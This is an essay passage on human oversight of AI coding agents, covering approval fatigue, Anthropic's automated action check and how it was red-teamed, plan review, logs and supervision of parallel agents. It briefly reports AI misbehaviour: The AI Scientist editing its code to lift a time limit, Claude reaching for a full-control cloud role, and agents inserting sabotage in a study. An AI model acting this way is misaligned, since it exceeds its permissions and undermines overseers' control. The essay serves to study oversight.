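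The programmer can approve each edit and command before it takes effect, which is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. They can also approve a plan and leave the agent to carry it out, or let it start without approval, watch it work and interrupt if something looks wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets people switch between these methods during a task. The initiative is mixed because the agent can also stop to ask a question.

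*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is close to the division that the argument from different strengths supports, although it shows what people chose to delegate, not who would have decided better. Each instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, so following everything takes a lot of reading.

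### Approval fatigue

After many harmless requests, people start approving them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this habit to Claude Code's original default of asking before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for a single action but rejected 39% of plans.

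Most requests are for routine commands, so someone who read every one might still approve nearly all of them. The 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people were careless. People may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. The comparison does show that users are willing to refuse the agent when they have a real choice to make.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. About 62% of users had at some point told the program to stop asking for approval for a certain kind of command, or had turned off approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off.

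Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check it had developed to review the agent's actions in place of the user.

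Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, while the check stopped it in 937 cases (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate did not change.

Anthropic also counted the cases in which the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it |
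|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers would have added almost nothing as a second safeguard because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%. Those commands may have been hard for people to catch too, although six is a small number.

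### What the experiment leaves open

The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, and the rarity of dangerous requests probably made them easier to miss, as in the low-prevalence effect. But fatigue during the session explains only part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a test environment. Asking for approval less often should help if habit is the cause, but it would do little for someone who reads the command and doesn't see the danger.

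Anthropic sells the product and has a commercial reason to want agents that run longer without stopping. The testers had no work of their own to lose, so programmers may be more careful with their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

An experiment cited in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some outside support for the finding that people miss a great deal. More than 100 developers worked with coding agents, and 94% failed to detect sabotage the agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

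The experiment doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This false-alarm rate corresponds to *f*, the share of correct outputs that the supervisor spoils, in the earlier model of a supervisor who corrects a machine. In its earlier article on building the check, Anthropic put the rate at about 0.4% in real use, but it has since strengthened the check, which may have changed the rate. Some false alarms are tolerable because a blocked agent can usually find another way to proceed or ask the user.

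Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the check on. This fits the experiment, but users chose how to work, so those who used the check may have had different kinds of projects. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

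In one of the company's own examples, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role that would have given full control of the cloud account. The check blocked it. A tired reviewer skimming the request could have missed the problem, because the command was about access to the account, which was roughly what they had asked for.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that it would extend the check to most Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible, but they will need to do more than read approval requests, which is what the testers did. For example, they could first try the change on a copy of the system.

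### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had described how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work between Claude's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

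Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The second method has some merit, because people can approve a request without reading it but must notice something before they interrupt.

But many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic classified 500,000 interruptions and found that people were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent in 32% of them. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns (32% of the 9% they interrupt). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere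 else* reports that experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone.

Whether 3% is enough depends on how often the agent makes mistakes that matter, which the study did not measure. A low number may even be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic acknowledges that a rise may mean only that people have taken on harder work. It adds that its default settings had pushed new users towards approving each action, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the program to suit their preferences.

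The agent starts much of the supervision itself. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. As with Waymo's cars, this works only for problems that the machine detects, so an agent that doesn't notice it has misunderstood the task won't ask about it.

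So the experienced users' method is probably better at keeping a project on course and worse at preventing sudden damage. An interruption can still correct a bad design after ten minutes' work, but it usually comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 about three months earlier. Someone who checks the work after 45 minutes has a lot to reconstruct before they can judge what to change.

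### Reviewing plans

If people judge plans better than single actions, an agent could ask them mainly about plans. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of dividing control between user and agent, with 48 participants. The agents operated live websites on a user's behalf, which raises many of the same problems as coding.

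The agent took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were visible. No strategy was best on every measure. Interviews and comments suggested that people needed to recognise when a risky moment called for their judgment, and that having a control available was not enough.

These results make sense if reviewing a plan mainly removes problems before the agent starts. A user who sees that the agent plans to buy tickets from a reseller can tell it to use the museum's own site. If the agent then picks the wrong date, the earlier review doesn't help the user notice. The Mars rover teams also judged plans in advance, but they could simulate the details, which someone booking tickets usually can't.

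An approved plan can also give false reassurance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

An agent can depart from a sound plan. The company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist to automate research, and the system's developers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Passi and Singh use this example in *The Oversight Fallacy* to show how a goal, a plan and its execution can differ. Someone who had reviewed only a plan to "run the experiment within the time limit" would have had no reason to object.

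### Better activity logs

Most agents keep a log of their actions and reasons so that people can check afterwards what happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, to see whether a better log would help participants find errors. They used an agent that browses the web and asks for approval before actions it can't reverse.

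In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once with the agent's ordinary log. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. Eight of nine attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart succeeded. In the ninth, the participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items in the cart but the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

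The second study compared three summaries of the log. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and they liked it least. They found the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart makes the process easy to see but can hide the step where the agent read the wrong price.

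For the third study, the researchers built an interface that set out the requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it (*g* = −0.65, where a negative number means less time), but it made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of their final judgments (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old log that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85).

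With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy. The extra speed is also useful, since people reached about equally good judgments with less work. The increase in misplaced confidence is harder to dismiss, because a person who is sure of a wrong answer won't check it again or ask a colleague. Staff at a company that introduced such a log might therefore report that supervision had improved while still missing as many errors as before.

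### Several agents at once

Programmers often start a second agent while they wait for the first. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at a time. A study they cite found that coding agents produce about 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), while an average adult reads about 5.3. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and three working continuously write about 19 to 26 times as fast.

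Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool for supervising several coding agents at once. It shows which tasks depend on others, what each agent has done and which agents are waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers worked on matched sets of short tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent at peak and found it less tiring to keep track of everything. Fourteen of them preferred it to their usual setup.

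However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents when they stepped in. In terms of fan-out, the tool seems to have cut the time agents spent waiting without making each intervention any better. An employer who measured only completed tasks would see a large improvement and might give each programmer more agents, even though the programmers were no better at judging the work.

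Anthropic has gone further in this direction than most companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, agents that staff ran interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff responded with what the report calls "meta-work", such as monitoring groups of agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. The share of such work rose from 10% to 22%, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report.

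According to the Korean summary, agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead attributes 80% of the delays in sessions to such waiting. The first version fits better with *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, in which Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, notes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

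Hochstein also observes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. That's a good point, because an idle agent costs little compared with a robotaxi stopped in traffic. If 80% of session time is waiting, human attention is scarce, but the company may not be losing anything. Managers who tried to eliminate the waiting could easily make things worse, because programmers can answer agents fastest by approving requests without reading them.

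### AI help and programmers' skills

Supervising an agent takes knowledge, and people may acquire less of it if an AI does the work. In the Claude Code sessions, novices achieved a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. When something had clearly gone wrong, experts still reached a verified success in 15% of sessions and novices in 4%.

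An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the ratings may not be independent. A person who sounds sure of what they want could score higher on both. Still, the link between expertise and success held when Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial of how AI help affects learning, which Anthropic published in January 2026 as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

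The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which matters because finding errors is a large part of supervising an agent. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code for them. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have been more likely to ask for explanations.

The trial measured what people learned in a single session, so it is evidence about how future supervisors will train. It can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, which is the separate problem of skill fade. The participants used an assistant that answered questions in a chat window. An agent that completes the whole task leaves the learner even less to do, so the effect on learning could well be larger.

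But supervisors may not need to know much about programming. In Anthropic's data, expertise meant understanding the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. If that gap stays small, the skill to protect is supervisors' knowledge of their own field, such as accounting.

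I would not rely on it for anything that has to be secure.

Passing tests and a satisfied user are good evidence that a script does what its owner wanted. Neither would reveal a security flaw that lets a stranger read the accounts, and an accountant is unlikely to spot such a flaw.

### Supporting the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users have to pursue their own goals, answer the agent's requests and judge its work all at once, while more text arrives than anyone can read. Over time they lose practice in the thinking that good supervision requires, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through training. If developers train later models on careless approvals, the models may learn that the approved actions were fine.

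They want developers to take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Developers would add pauses at important moments and displays that help a person catch up after looking away. Employers would train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between jobs and make sure they keep practising their own skills.

Passi and Singh reach similar conclusions from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a chance to intervene is useless unless people also know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. They would divide the responsibility between the companies that build agents and those that deploy them, so that users don't take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

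The diagnosis is convincing about attention. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, rather than from supervising agents. The remedies also work only if users leave them on, and many users switched off the pauses that Claude Code already had. Users might be more willing to keep a few well-chosen pauses than a hundred routine ones, but researchers still have to show that people catch more errors with them.

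### Moving control before and after the run

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people do most of their oversight work when the agent is not running. Its example is an agent that handles email for a professor who leads a research group. She would save little time if she approved every reply, but she could miss a serious breach of confidence if she only looked at monthly statistics.

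She would instead write down in advance what the agent may do, what it must never disclose, which values should guide it and when it must consult her. Afterwards she would inspect its records and revise the rules. Of Sheridan's five functions, she would plan and teach before the run and learn after it. She would monitor and intervene much less, mainly when her rules require the agent to consult her.

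This approach gives people the work that the experiments suggest they do best. Staff on the Perseverance mission already work in a similar way when they approve a set of limits and learn later which schedule the rover followed. But rules cover only what their author foresaw, and inspecting the records afterwards can't unsend a confidential email. The professor also has to find the breach in the log, which may be as hard as finding the wrong total for aquarium tickets.

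Baum and colleagues hold that she would be answerable for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. They distinguish cases where her rules were wrong from cases where the agent failed to follow them. The distinction matters for fairness, because if she forbade the agent to share unpublished results and it did so anyway, she may owe her colleagues an explanation, but the company that built the agent has more to answer for.

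### Giving routine checks to machines

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having a machine review routine actions, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option. Fitts and colleagues suggested in 1951 that machines should monitor people. In these systems, one machine monitors another, and the person deals mainly with the goal, the plan and the finished work.

The evidence for this is strong but narrow. The check stopped far more clearly dangerous commands than the testers did, and fatigue did not affect it. Someone still has to decide whether the work is worth doing and whether the result is what the user wanted. The check could also miss the same problems as the agent it reviews, especially if the same company built both.

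Someone also has to test the check itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried it on synthetic examples designed to make it fail. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures don't measure how much it misses in ordinary use, where dangerous actions are rarer and usually accidental. Regular tests with planted commands could show whether the check still works as agents change, without relying on users to notice failures.

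A programmer could combine these approaches by setting limits, reviewing the plan, leaving routine actions to the check and inspecting the result. The disagreement is about how much a person should do while the agent is running. Anthropic compared its check with people clicking through a long series of requests, the arrangement Mitchell and colleagues criticise. Nobody has yet compared the check with rested, trained reviewers who see only a few important decisions. For now, the experiment is a good reason to stop relying on routine approvals, but a much weaker one to give up human supervision during the run.

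Such a comparison needs an agreed measure of success. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also want oversight to work in several layers, so that one person corrects individual outputs while others look for patterns across many cases and enforce the rules. For example, a team that reviews thousands of coding sessions can see which kinds of bad command programmers keep approving, even though a programmer who approves one may never learn of the mistake.

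Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how well they oversee their agents' actions, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its own figures. The most useful figures would include both the harmful actions that got through and the harmless ones that people or software blocked.
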